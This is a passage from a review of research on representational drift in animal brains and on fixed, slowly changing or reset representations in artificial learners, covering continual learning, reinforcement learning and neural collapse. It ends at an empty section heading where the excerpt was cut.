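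A change in how the mice ran could have caused some of this, so for each cell the researchers fitted a model that predicted its activity from the mouse's running and position, the type of trial and the rewards. A model fitted on one day worked well on neighboring days but, on average, had no predictive value after several weeks. Only about 7% of cells kept a consistent relationship to behavior over intervals of 10 to 20 days. Overall properties of the population, such as the proportion of cells with a preferred place in the maze, barely changed.

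### Testing a single fixed readout

A readout that Driscoll and colleagues fitted on one day could still distinguish the two kinds of trial weeks later, less accurately but better than chance. But telling left from right is an easy test. In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) used recordings from four of the same mice for a harder test, in which linear readouts had to estimate the mouse's position, speed and direction of view from moment to moment. Each readout can represent a single downstream neuron, with the readout's weights as the strengths of the neuron's connections.

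When the researchers fitted a new readout for each day, the average error in position was 47 cm in a maze 4.5 m long. Guessing gives an error of about 1.5 m. Each day's readout did worse on other days, and the loss grew with the time between them. But many different readouts work equally well on a single day, and the fitting procedure may simply have picked one that does not last. Rule and colleagues therefore looked for one set of weights that minimized the error over the whole period:

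total error = sum over all days and moments of (true position − weighted sum of cell activities)²

The fixed readout worked on recordings of 101 to 146 cells per mouse, made in 7 to 10 sessions over 7 to 15 days. It was slightly less accurate than readouts fitted to each day separately, and the difference was statistically significant.

The calculation used recordings from every day, whereas a brain would have to set its connections before the later activity occurred. The result shows that a good fixed readout existed, but not whether a mouse could have found it.

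Rule and colleagues also simulated random drift that damaged single-day readouts as quickly as the real drift did. A fixed readout did much worse on the simulated data, so the real drift was not purely random. For three of the four mice, they reproduced the real result by confining the simulated drift to between 14 and 26 directions, about a fifth of those available.

Rule and colleagues then scored how well the real drift aligned with different directions of neural activity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect alignment. The average score was 0.36 for the directions in which activity already varied between similar trials. The score was only 0.15 for the directions that encoded the mouse's location, but this was still more than random drift would produce. They conclude that drift would eventually ruin any readout with fixed weights, but this is an extrapolation, since their longest set of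 recordings covered 15 days.

### How behavior survives

Redundancy protects a readout when cells drop out. Suppose a readout adds the activity of 100 cells active only on white trials and subtracts that of 100 cells active only on black trials. Each active cell contributes 1, so a white trial scores 100 and a black trial −100. If 60 cells in each group fall silent, the scores shrink to 40 and −40, and the readout still classifies both correctly. If those 60 cells instead switch to responding only on the other type of trial, a white trial scores 40 − 60 = −20, and the readout misclassifies it as black.

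The cells that Driscoll and colleagues recorded mostly gained or lost a preference. Only about 5% reversed their preference, whereas randomly reshuffling the cells would have given 45% to 50%. This largely explains why the fixed readout could still tell left from right. A readout using more cells also held up better over time.

Some changes in neural activity do not affect a readout because they are orthogonal to its weights. In a large population, even random changes are usually nearly orthogonal to them. A random change of length 1 among 100 cells has, on average, 1% of its squared length along any one direction, so it typically shifts a readout with a weight vector of length 1 by about 0.1. After 100 independent changes, the typical total shift is about 1. A fixed readout can therefore keep working despite random drift for a while, but something must confine or correct the drift over longer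 periods.

In some cases, drift does seem to occur outside the directions of neural activity that encode information. Keinath, Mosser and Brandon (2022), in *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, recorded for more than a month from the hippocampus, an area important for memory and navigation. The changes were at right angles to the directions that distinguished one context from another. A readout of context could therefore stay fixed even though individual cells changed, whereas the readouts of position in Rule and colleagues' study gradually became less accurate.

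The third possibility is that the readout keeps adjusting. Rule and colleagues estimated how much adjustment this would take. They first fitted a readout for each day, penalising weight changes between days. They then tried a simple learning rule that adjusts each weight slightly whenever the readout makes an error.

| Readout | Weight change needed |
|---|---|
| Daily readouts, to match the accuracy of unrestricted daily fits | 12–25% per session |
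| Simple learning rule, to match the fixed readout | About 10% per day |
| Same rule, with 1,238 cells pooled from several mice | Less than 4% per day |
| Same rule, with simulated random drift | 93% per day |

The learning rule needed less change than the daily readouts partly because it only had to match the fixed readout, which was an easier target, though it did so without hindsight. A neuron in the cortex typically receives at least ten times as many inputs as the readouts in the first two rows, so the change it needs may be closer to that in the third. Rule and colleagues think real synapses, the connections between neurons, can change at these rates.

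A readout that adjusts can still work when different cells become active, as long as the information remains available. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, describe a model of drift in which the places that individual cells responded to changed dramatically, but the similarity between the representations of any two places stayed nearly constant. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, tracked drift across more than 110,000 cells in four regions over 47 days. Population activity had a simple geometry that mirrored the layout of the maze.

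A readout can also use this structure to adjust more efficiently. Godin and Thivierge (2026), in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, simulated a readout that continually estimates the few patterns that dominate a network's activity and learns weights only for those patterns. It learned faster than a standard method and with smaller weight changes. This held even when the dominant patterns were shifting, as long as they shifted slowly enough for the readout to track them.

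Both learning rules also require an error signal. A mouse in a maze gets plenty of feedback because it can see where it is and whether it has earned a reward, but an animal gets none on a skill it has not used for months. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that an animal could lose an unpractised association if the readout goes too long without an update. Their mice performed the task almost daily, so the animals' stable behaviour is weak evidence of how well a memory survives drift without practice.

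### Why the activity changes

Synapses form and disappear constantly, even without any signal to learn from. This turnover is an obvious cause of drift, but van der Veldt and colleagues argue that it can't be the only one, because without other changes to compensate, it would gradually erase what the animal had learned. Rule and colleagues' finding that drift is partly systematic is also evidence against random turnover being the only cause.

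Drift may also occur because the brain keeps learning after performance has leveled off and so moves among equally good solutions, as linear networks do when their training continues. In animals, the main evidence is that drift depends on experience as well as time. *Hebbian learning accounts for the effects of experience and novel exposure* (2025) describes two kinds of drift in the hippocampus of mice on a familiar track. The locations where cells are active change in proportion to the time the mouse spends exploring the track, while changes in the cells' average activity depend on the time between sessions. Experience and time therefore seem to act through at least partly different processes.

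Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, worked out which experiences produce drift in several simple networks. In one of them, the network learns to represent the input directions that vary most and to ignore the rest. After learning, an example that contains only relevant input produces no correction, and neither does one that contains only irrelevant input. An example that contains both pushes the weights slightly off the solution. Learning pulls them back, but often to a different point among the equally good solutions. When the irrelevant input is weak, the rate of drift is approximately

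drift rate = η³ × v² × (m − 1) × (n − m) ÷ 8

Here η is the learning rate, n is the number of inputs and m is the number of outputs, so the network ignores n − m directions. Each relevant direction has a variance of 1, and each ignored direction has a variance of v. Doubling v makes drift four times as fast. With 30 outputs, increasing the number of inputs from 50 to 80 makes drift 2.5 times as fast, because the number of ignored directions rises from 20 to 50. This kind of drift stops if there are no ignored directions.

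Random noise in the synapses also causes drift, but this drift does not depend on the ignored input. Experimenters could therefore try to separate the two causes by varying the number of distracting stimuli, for example by adding irrelevant smells to a task in which mice detect a particular smell. Pashakhanloo found no animal study that had specifically examined the effect of irrelevant stimuli on drift.

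Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, propose a mechanism in which no synapse has to change. A cell's excitability, or how readily it becomes active for a given input, can vary over minutes or days for many biochemical reasons. Lower excitability weakens the cell's response and, in a network whose cells inhibit each other, also reduces the inhibition its neighbors receive. The neighbors then respond to some of the stimuli that the first cell used to cover, and their preferences shift toward its preference. Their activity makes up for most of the first cell's lost contribution, so a readout with fixed weights still works.

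Haimerl and Machens simulated these changes in neural activity in a network of 2,592 cells that represented images. Small changes in excitability made cells join and leave the active population at about the rate Driscoll and colleagues had measured. A readout fitted to one simulated day failed on later days, as in the real recordings, although the network's built-in readout kept working. The fitted readout failed because it relied on the cells' preferences on that day, which reflected their excitability at the time as well as the fixed connections. A readout fitted to many days recovered most of the lost accuracy.

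This offers another interpretation of Rule and colleagues' results. The failure of their single-day readouts may reflect how the readouts were fitted more than any difficulty a downstream area would have, and more days of recording might reveal a better fixed readout. But Haimerl and Machens built their network to have a stable readout, so it shows only that this explanation is possible. Their model makes a prediction that could rule the explanation out. Changes in excitability can shift a cell's preferred direction only so far, because its connections stay the same. When they instead simulated drift caused by synaptic changes, preferred directions eventually shifted to any angle, including complete reversal.

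### Codes that barely change

Drift is common but not universal. Van der Veldt and colleagues describe hippocampal cells with exceptionally stable preferred places in bats flying fixed routes. Haimerl and Machens add that changes in the flight path could account for all the apparent drift in those recordings. In monkeys, cells that respond to faces can keep their preferences for months.

A zebra finch sings one song with very little variation, and precisely timed activity in a brain area called HVC drives it. This activity barely drifts when the bird sings the most stereotyped form of its song, but it can drift after sleep and during undirected singing, which seems to serve as practice.

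Mouse brains also contain stable codes. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* compared mice before and after they had learned the rule of a maze. Over four days, the spatial preferences of cells in the prefrontal cortex were more stable in the mice that had learned it. *Distinct roles of cortical layer 5 subtypes in associative learning* followed two types of cell in a single layer of the cortex over five days of training. One type mostly kept its responses while the other reorganized, so nearby cells can differ considerably in stability. Both studies were too short to rule out the slower drift that Driscoll and colleagues saw.

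Van der Veldt and colleagues find that drift tends to be slow in areas close to sensory input or motor output and fastest in the hippocampus. They suggest that each area adds its own changes to those it receives from earlier areas. Drift in an intermediate area such as the parietal cortex may do less harm if the areas on either side stay stable, though the parietal cortex still has to communicate with them.

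Some measured drift may come from changes in what the animal looks at or does. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eye movements of 14 adults as they looked freely at photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. A person's gaze differed more between two viewings of the same photograph when more sessions separated them. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each photograph that the person had looked at less and fed the results into an artificial network modeled on the visual system. The network's weights stayed fixed, but its activity for two viewings of the same photograph also became less similar as more sessions separated them.

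The number of sessions between two viewings explained only about 0.1% of the variation in how much gaze differed. Yuan and colleagues did not record neural activity, and they rescaled their distances for each photograph, so they can't tell how much of the drift in real recordings comes from gaze. They present gaze changes as adding to drift that arises inside the brain. They also cite work in which accounting for running speed and pupil size reduced the measured drift in several cortical areas.

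Driscoll and colleagues accounted for running and position, and neural activity varied much less with a mouse's behaviour on a trial than with the passage of time. But their model did not include where the mice looked. Changes in where they looked could therefore explain part of the parietal drift, although there is no evidence that they explain most of it.

### Whether learning something new speeds up drift

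If drift comes from learning, we might expect new learning to speed up drift in old representations. Van der Veldt and colleagues report conflicting results on this. They cite Pashakhanloo's networks as evidence that additional tasks make drift faster. But Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv (2024), in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*, found that new experiences in other places slowed the drift of mice's representations of a familiar environment.

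The two studies changed different things, so the conflict between them is weaker than it looks. Pashakhanloo presented irrelevant stimuli in the same stream of input as the relevant ones, and notes that the study did not include stimuli from a separate context. In the network described above, an example that contains only irrelevant input causes no correction once learning is complete. Visits to a separate environment would therefore not cause the kind of drift that Pashakhanloo studied, but the theory does not explain why they would slow it. *Hebbian learning accounts for the effects of experience and novel exposure* offers a model intended to explain both effects in the hippocampus.

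Driscoll and colleagues also taught two of their mice to respond to two new wall patterns in the same maze. During this learning, the cells' activity changed more within each session but did not drift measurably faster from day to day. With only two mice, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

*Hippocampal remapping induced by new behavior is mediated by spatial context* reports that learning a new rule in a familiar environment made hippocampal activity change more when mice returned to the old rule. This would fit the idea that new learning disturbs an old representation mainly when both share a context. But the paper's reviewers suspected that the mice had simply spent more time in that environment, which is enough to increase drift. Any test of new learning has to keep the amount of practice on the old task equal.

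### Harmless, a by-product or useful

There is strong evidence that drift is compatible with good performance. Mice performed the maze task almost perfectly while cells in a brain area needed for the task changed their responses. Rule and colleagues showed that a simple readout could still access the information with modest adjustments. These findings apply to a well-practiced task and do not mean that every part of the brain can drift as much without harm.

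Van der Veldt and colleagues go further and argue that drift is a by-product of turnover and new learning, which keep disturbing old representations, and of repairs by the brain that restore performance but not the original activity. The effect of practice supports this, as does the finding that drift slows with age, when turnover and plasticity also decline. Elyasaf and colleagues' result counts against the simplest version of the account, in which any new learning adds to drift. The account also relies on artificial networks, where drift has no obvious benefit for preserving old tasks.

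Driscoll and colleagues suggested that drift lets the brain add new information without disrupting what it already represents. In their two mice, cells that responded to the new wall patterns were especially likely to have responded to the familiar ones within the previous ten days, so the changing pool of active cells seemed to take on the new associations. But this overlap could also occur if some cells were more excitable at the time, whether or not their drift helped the mice learn.

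Maanasa Natrajan and James Fitzgerald propose that drift lets a network find solutions with sparser activity that better withstand disturbances to its connections. This is plausible, since equally accurate solutions can differ greatly in how well they tolerate noise. But their case is theoretical, and bats and finches can perform a fixed skill very well with little drift. As with the anchored image classifiers, showing that drift itself is useful would require changing its rate while keeping practice and ordinary learning the same.

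## Learners that keep their features fixed or change them slowly

Bats and zebra finches can perform a skill well while the neural activity behind it barely drifts. Some artificial learners also do best when their representations change slowly or not at all. An extreme example is RanDumb, an image classifier whose hidden layer is never trained. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built it for *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* to test whether networks learn useful features when they train on a stream of images and see each one only once.

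### A hidden layer that never learns

RanDumb works in four steps.

1. Before training, draw thousands of random vectors, each with one entry per pixel value. They never change.
2. For each image, take the dot product of its pixels with every random vector, and record the cosine and the sine of each result. These numbers, about 25,000 in all, are the representation.
3. Add the representation to a running average for the image's class. Also update one covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Then discard the image.
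4. To classify a new image, pick the class with the nearest average, after using the covariance matrix to put all the features on a common scale.

The random vectors make the dot product between two images' representations, suitably scaled, approximate a standard measure of similarity:

similarity = exp(−γ × squared distance between the images)

With γ set to 1, as in the experiments, two images a distance of 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.78, and two a distance of 2 apart have a similarity of 0.02. Each image therefore resembles only its close neighbors, and a linear readout of these features can separate classes with curved boundaries in pixel space.

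The rescaling in the last step can change which class an image is assigned to. Suppose two classes have averages of (0, 0) and (10, 2), and a new image has the features (6, 0). The second average is nearer, at a distance of 4.5 compared with 6. But if the standard deviation is 10 for the first feature and 1 for the second, the rescaled distances are 0.6 to the first class and 2.0 to the second, so the image is assigned to the first class.

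An average does not depend on the order of the numbers, so learning a new class can't overwrite the average of an old one. Old classes can still become harder to recognize as the number of classes grows.

In the benchmark closest to RanDumb's design, classes arrived one at a time. After the last class, each method had to choose among all of them.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
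|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanDumb | 98.3% | 55.6% | 28.6% | 17.7% |
| RanDumb's readout on raw pixels | 88.0% | 41.6% | 19.0% | 12.9% |
| PEC, which trains a small network for each class | 92.3% | 58.9% | 26.5% | 14.9% |
| VAE-GC, which learns its features | 84.0% | 42.7% | 19.7% | 12.1% |
| Replay with 500 stored images | 84.4% | 40.6% | 12.5% | 5.7% |
| EWC, which anchors weights | 10.1% | 10.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
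| Network trained once through all the data together | 98.3% | 74.2% | 33.0% | 25.3% |

RanDumb beat the best earlier method, PEC, on three of the four collections. It also did well in benchmarks that gave competing methods more favorable conditions, such as several classes at a time or unlimited training on each task. It lost some comparisons when those methods could store more images. GDumb, which trains a fresh network on the stored images alone, reached 61.2% on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored images. OnPro, which combines stored images with heavy data augmentation, reached 57.8% with only 100, though it did worse than RanDumb on CIFAR-100.

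These results are better evidence about one-pass training than about learned features in general. Even joint training, in which the network sees all the classes together, reached only 33.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in a single pass, so no method had much chance to learn good features. Prabhu and colleagues accept this and argue that the benchmarks are too restrictive for studying representation learning. On CIFAR-10, where one pass was enough to learn useful features, joint training beat the random features by almost 19 points.

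Some of RanDumb's lead also comes from its readout. On CIFAR-100, that readout did better on raw pixels than any replay method in the same benchmark did with a trained network. This fits Lanzillotta and colleagues' finding that readouts need more old data than features do.

### Separating the features from the readout

Later work on graphs makes it possible to separate the two effects. Donghi, Zambon and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Randomized Representations in Online Continual Graph Learning*, classified items that arrive one after another and have links to each other, such as research papers and their citations. A fixed random network turned each item and its neighbors into a list of 2,048 features, and only the readout learned. These are the results on CoraFull, a citation network:

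| Features | Readout or method | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random and fixed | Plain gradient descent | 32.1% |
| Random and fixed | Gradient descent with replay | 55.7% |
| Random and fixed | Running averages, as in RanDumb | 64.0% |
| Trained throughout | Best existing method | 40.5% |

Even with fixed features, a readout trained by plain gradient descent forgot most of what it had learned. But with a readout that resists forgetting, fixed features did better than trained ones. On the six data streams where Donghi and colleagues compared them, fixed features with running averages beat the best trained network by 4 to 38 percentage points.

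Fixing the features also sacrificed little accuracy on CoraFull. When all the data were available at once, a readout on random features reached 66.1% and a fully trained network 67.6%. The running averages no longer helped when papers arrived in order of publication date, an order in which the mix of subjects hardly changed. They reached 66.7%, slightly below the 67.6% of plain gradient descent on the same random features.

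For photographs, it is more practical to freeze features that a network has already learned from a large collection. Prabhu and colleagues put their readout on a frozen pretrained network and taught it car models, mostly one at a time. Their method reached 67.1% accuracy, compared with 18.2% for SLCA, which kept training the network. Joint training on all the cars did better, at 86.9%. Other methods add a wide random layer on top of the pretrained network. *Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection* (2026) warns that adding random features without guidance can amplify numerical errors as the readout updates.

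### How much the features should change

In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) varied how much a network's features change during training, rather than freezing them completely. They divided the network's output by a factor with an adjustable part, γ0. The larger γ0 is, the more the hidden layer has to change to produce a given change in the output. When γ0 is close to 0, the hidden layer barely changes and the network learns almost as if its features were fixed. When γ0 is 1, the features change substantially.

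More feature learning was always better when the network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes together. When the classes came in successive tasks, the final error was lowest at a γ0 of about 0.1. Increasing γ0 to that value made the network much better at learning new tasks and increased forgetting only slightly, but forgetting rose sharply at higher values. The researchers suspect that part of this jump comes from the learning rate, which they increased with the square of γ0.

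The best setting depended on how similar the tasks were. With shuffled digits, making the shuffles more alike moved the best setting toward 1. Another experiment used TinyImageNet photographs, with either few or many classes per task. With 40 classes per task, the network learned features on the first task that also suited the later ones, so later training hardly changed them. More feature learning could then even reduce forgetting. A network can therefore benefit from changing its features a lot at first and very little afterward, which is also how a frozen pretrained network works.

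Graldi and colleagues did not combine this control with replay. The features in Si and Qin's image networks could drift because replay kept correcting the answers on old tasks, so the best amount of feature change may well be larger when old examples remain available.

### Slow predictions in a changing environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial from rewards. Many such agents estimate a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward they can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. Successor features split this estimate into two parts:

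Q-value = sum over features of (expected future amount of the feature × reward per unit of the feature)

The expected amounts are the successor features. Suppose one feature marks reaching a green box and another a yellow box, and each step of delay multiplies a feature's value by 0.9. An action that leads to the green box on the third step has successor features of (0.81, 0). If the green box brings a reward of 1 and the yellow box −1, the Q-value is 0.81. If the rewards swap, the Q-value of the same course of action becomes −0.81, and the agent only has to learn the new rewards. But if the floor becomes slippery and the agent needs five steps, the first successor feature falls to 0.66, and the agent has to learn this new prediction.

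In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) studied the harder case, in which the predictions themselves go out of date. Their agents learned ten features instead of receiving named ones. One group had to find the green box and avoid the yellow one in a set of four rooms, seeing only the view in front of them. On each step, the environment could replace the agent's action with a random one, with a probability that rose and fell in a noisy wave between 0 and 45%. The two boxes also swapped rewards, and the agents went through the pair of tasks twice.

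Other agents controlled simulated half-cheetahs, two-legged walkers, quadrupeds and humanoids. They earned rewards for walking or running forward. Body mass changed every ten episodes, also following a noisy wave, and the agents did not receive the current mass as an input.

The researchers compared two ways of adding plasticity with two ways of adding stability. To add plasticity, they either gave the agent a new trainable last layer partway through training, without changing its output at that moment, or repeatedly reset the units that contributed least. To add stability, they used either a version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) that needs no task boundaries, or a method called synaptic consolidation.

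Synaptic consolidation keeps several copies of the weights in a chain. Only the first copy learns from the gradient and controls behavior. After each update, every copy moves a little toward its neighbors, and copies further down the chain move more slowly. Suppose a weight is 1 in the first two copies, and training moves the first copy to 2. If the first copy then moves 10% of the way toward the second, it falls to 1.9, while the second, moving 1% of the way toward the first, rises to about 1.01. A brief change therefore fades, but a change that training keeps reinforcing gradually spreads down the chain.

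Both stabilizing methods beat both ways of adding plasticity, and synaptic consolidation worked better than EWC. Resetting the least useful units generally did not improve on the unmodified agent, and with the humanoid, learning collapsed completely. Larger networks did not close the gap, so the benefit of the extra copies of the weights did not come only from added capacity.

Chua and colleagues also compared consolidating the successor features with consolidating a network that estimates Q-values directly. In the slippery rooms, consolidating the successor features worked better at every level of change. For the simulated bodies, which option worked better depended on how the mass changed.

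| Change in mass | Better target for consolidation |
|---|---|
| Mild, along a repeating wave | Q-values |
| Moderate, along a repeating wave | Successor features for the humanoid and half-cheetah, Q-values for the quadruped and walker |
| Severe, along a repeating wave | Successor features |
| Along a wave that does not repeat | Successor features for the half-cheetah and walker, Q-values for the quadruped and humanoid |
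| Random drift around an average | About equal |

The researchers attribute the weaker results in the last two rows to masses that are harder to predict. Successor features without consolidation were not enough either, since they worked well for the half-cheetah and walker but not for the two more complex bodies.

The best agents did more than freeze what they had learned. Using at least six copies generally worked better than using three, so the slow copies helped. But when agents could adjust how much they drew on each copy beyond the first, those controlling simulated bodies drew most on the faster ones.

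Chua and colleagues conclude that stability is the main bottleneck under gradual change, but they did not measure plasticity directly. Adding plasticity helps only if an agent has lost some, so it may have failed to help here because these agents could still learn well. That would agree with the conclusion for these tasks, but it leaves open what would happen to an agent that had lost the ability to learn.

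### Agents that improve after a reset

In an earlier study, *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that erasing part of a network helped considerably. They described a tendency of agents to overfit their first experiences and then learn poorly from later ones. In an extreme demonstration, they let an agent controlling a quadruped collect 100 experiences, updated it 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new experiences.

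The researchers gave everything another failing agent had stored to a newly initialized agent, which quickly learned to run. The later data therefore did not cause the failure, since the failing agent had collected what it needed but could not learn from it.

To remedy this, they periodically reinitialized part or all of the network but kept the replay buffer, the store of past experiences. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered quickly. The benefit depended on the number of updates per step of new experience. The scores below are for agents controlling simulated bodies, on a scale up to 1,000, averaged over the middle half of the runs.

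| Updates per step | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401 | 500 |
| 9 | 628 | 459 |
| 32 | 651 | 301 |
| 128 | 584 | 149 |
| 256 | 520 | 39 |

At one update per step, resets seemed to do harm, although the confidence intervals overlap. At 32, they more than doubled the score.

Even these agents kept their buffer through each reset. When the researchers emptied it as well, the agents had to learn almost from scratch. For Atari games, where an agent must learn useful features from images, resetting only the last layer worked best. It raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.48 of the human level, whereas resetting the whole network clearly hurt. The Atari result supports replacing a readout while keeping the features, much as Anthes and colleagues recommend to reduce forgetting.

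Later work casts doubt on the overfitting explanation. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the experiment with 1,000 early experiences and found that the agent's Q-values had grown enormously, even for actions it had already tried. Overfitting should have made the values for those actions accurate. An agent trains each Q-value toward the reward it received plus its own estimate for the next step, so one overestimate can raise others. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99 per step, no correct Q-value can exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100.

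After the early overtraining, the agents could eventually learn again, but only slowly, because they first had to unlearn the inflated values. Hussing and colleagues prevented the problem by rescaling the feature vector that feeds the Q-value readout to a length of 1. With this change, the agent started learning immediately. In ordinary training with eight updates per step, it performed about as well as an agent with resets and 32 updates per step. Constraining the representation thus provided much of the benefit that resets had provided by erasing it. The researchers say their results only partly challenge the overfitting explanation, and agents can still fail for other reasons.

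Resets do not fully remove the influence of early data either. By step one million, an agent that samples evenly from all its stored experiences will have replayed one from step 10,000 between six and seven times as often as one from step 500,000. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) found that an agent with repeated resets still overfitted its early data, and proposed replaying old experiences less often. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) calls resets a drastic step and notes that nobody fully understands why they work. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) found that more updates per step required more frequent resets, and that resets could also destroy useful structure the network had formed.

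### Conditions behind the opposite results

| | Prabhu and colleagues | Chua and colleagues | Nikishin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What worked | Fixed features | Slowly changing weights | Periodic resets |
| Reuse of data | None | Replay from a buffer of up to a million steps | Greatest benefit with many updates per step |
| What changes | The classes, abruptly | The floor or the body, gradually | Only the agent's own behavior |
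| Whether old knowledge is needed again | Yes, the test covers every class | Yes, when the change repeats | Yes, the task stays the same |

Data reuse has the best evidence, because Nikishin and colleagues varied it while keeping the tasks and the algorithm the same. Resets went from possibly harmful to very helpful as the number of updates per step rose. Chua and colleagues did not vary this number, and they added plasticity mainly by giving the network a single new last layer, rather than by repeatedly resetting a network with a full buffer. A fairer test of the disagreement would run their agents on changing bodies at both 1 and 32 updates per step, with and without full resets.

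Whether fixed features help can depend more on the amount of data in each phase than on the speed of change. Chua and colleagues suggest that abrupt changes may require more plasticity than gradual ones, but fixed features still perform better in RanDumb's experiments, where classes arrive as abruptly as possible. A network in those experiments sees each image only once, so it has little opportunity to learn features better than random ones.

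Slow weights probably also help more when old conditions return, because they preserve what an agent learned about a heavy body until the body becomes heavy again. The advantage of stabilizing successor features shrank or disappeared when the mass stopped following a repeating pattern. However, a mass that varies within limits often returns close to an old value even without a regular pattern, so these experiments do not show what happens when old conditions never return.

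Fixed features also help less with problems that earlier training covered poorly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained digit classifiers on data in which some classes were much rarer than others, then trained them further with rewards for correct answers. The more uneven the original data, the longer the networks took to learn the rare classes. Training mainly on those classes helped at first, but the networks later began to forget the common ones. The researchers found a similar trade-off in language models trained by reinforcement learning. The models' features barely changed, and training on a mixture of problems mostly improved performance on the easier ones. Training on hard problems did more to expand the range of problems the models could solve, but when it went on for long, the models got worse at easy problems.

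## Classifiers whose classes form tight, evenly spaced clusters

A network can be rigid because its features are frozen or its weights change slowly, or because its representations have a tightly constrained geometry. Neural collapse is the best-known example of the second kind of rigidity. In neural collapse, an image classifier gives nearly the same hidden activity to every training image of a class and spaces the classes evenly.

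### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies almost every training image correctly. The loss can still fall at that point, because the network can become more confident in its right answers. They trained 480 networks of three standard types on seven image collections, with equally many images per class. Four properties emerged together in the last hidden layer and the readout:

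1. The activity for each image moves toward the average for its class, until images of the same class barely differ.
2. The class averages, measured from the average of all classes, become equally long and form equal angles with each other.
3. The readout's weights for each class come to point in the same direction as that class's average.
4. The network's answers come to follow a simple rule, which is to pick the class with the nearest average.

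The arrangement of the class averages is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short. For K classes, the cosine between any two centered averages is

cosine = −1 ÷ (K − 1)

No arrangement with equal angles can spread the classes further apart. If K unit vectors all have the same pairwise cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This cannot be negative, so c cannot fall below −1/(K − 1).

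| Classes | Cosine between two class averages | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 10 | −0.11 | 96.4° |
| 100 | −0.01 | 90.6° |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.1° |

As *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026) notes, the angles approach right angles when there are very many classes.

In a fully collapsed network, the cluster for cats is no closer to the cluster for dogs than to the cluster for trucks. This geometry is still specific to the task, because the labels treat every pair of different classes alike. The geometry that best tolerates weight noise in a two-layer linear network is also task-specific. Other tasks can produce other geometries. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) argues that in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, the structure of the task governs the geometry.

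Papyan and colleagues credited this "rigid structure" with better generalization and robustness because both tended to improve as the networks collapsed. But both could also have improved for some other reason as training continued. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) questions the link and reports that a ResNet-18 that collapsed on its CIFAR-10 training images did not collapse on test images.

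### Detecting unknown classes and learning them

A classifier in use may be given images of things it was never trained on. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tested how collapse affects how well a network handles such images. They trained networks on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, then ran two tests using eight other collections, including birds, aircraft, flowers and pets.

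In the detection test, the network has to flag images from unknown classes. Each image's score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its class scores. An image with class scores of 10, 0 and 0 gets 10.0, while one with 2, 1 and 1 gets 2.6. The researchers set a threshold that 95% of images from the known classes pass. The detection error is the percentage of unknown images that also pass. Chance performance is an error of 95%, because random scores would pass known and unknown images at the same rate.

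In the transfer test, the researchers froze the network, trained a probe on its hidden activity to tell the new classes apart, and measured the probe's error on fresh images. The error indicates how well the frozen features distinguish those classes. If further training could not restore missing distinctions, the network would also have lost plasticity.

The collapse score is the variance of images around their class averages, divided by the variance of the averages themselves and then by the number of classes. Lower scores mean tighter clusters. Suppose two classes have averages of 1 and −1 along a line. If the images of each class have a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is 0.25 ÷ 1 ÷ 2, or 0.125. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, the score falls to 0.005.

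Across the layers of VGG17, an image network that the researchers adapted from the standard VGG-19, the degree of collapse had a correlation of 0.77 with success at detection and −0.60 with success at transfer, based on four of the outside collections. The same contrast appeared between the encoder, which contains most of each network's layers, and the small projector that connects it to the readout. The errors below are averages over all eight collections.

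| Network and part | Collapse score | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

In ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the more collapsed projector was better at detection and worse at transfer, as in the other two networks. But it still failed to detect 83.2% of the unknown images, which is not far from chance.

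### Why compression can help one job and hurt the other

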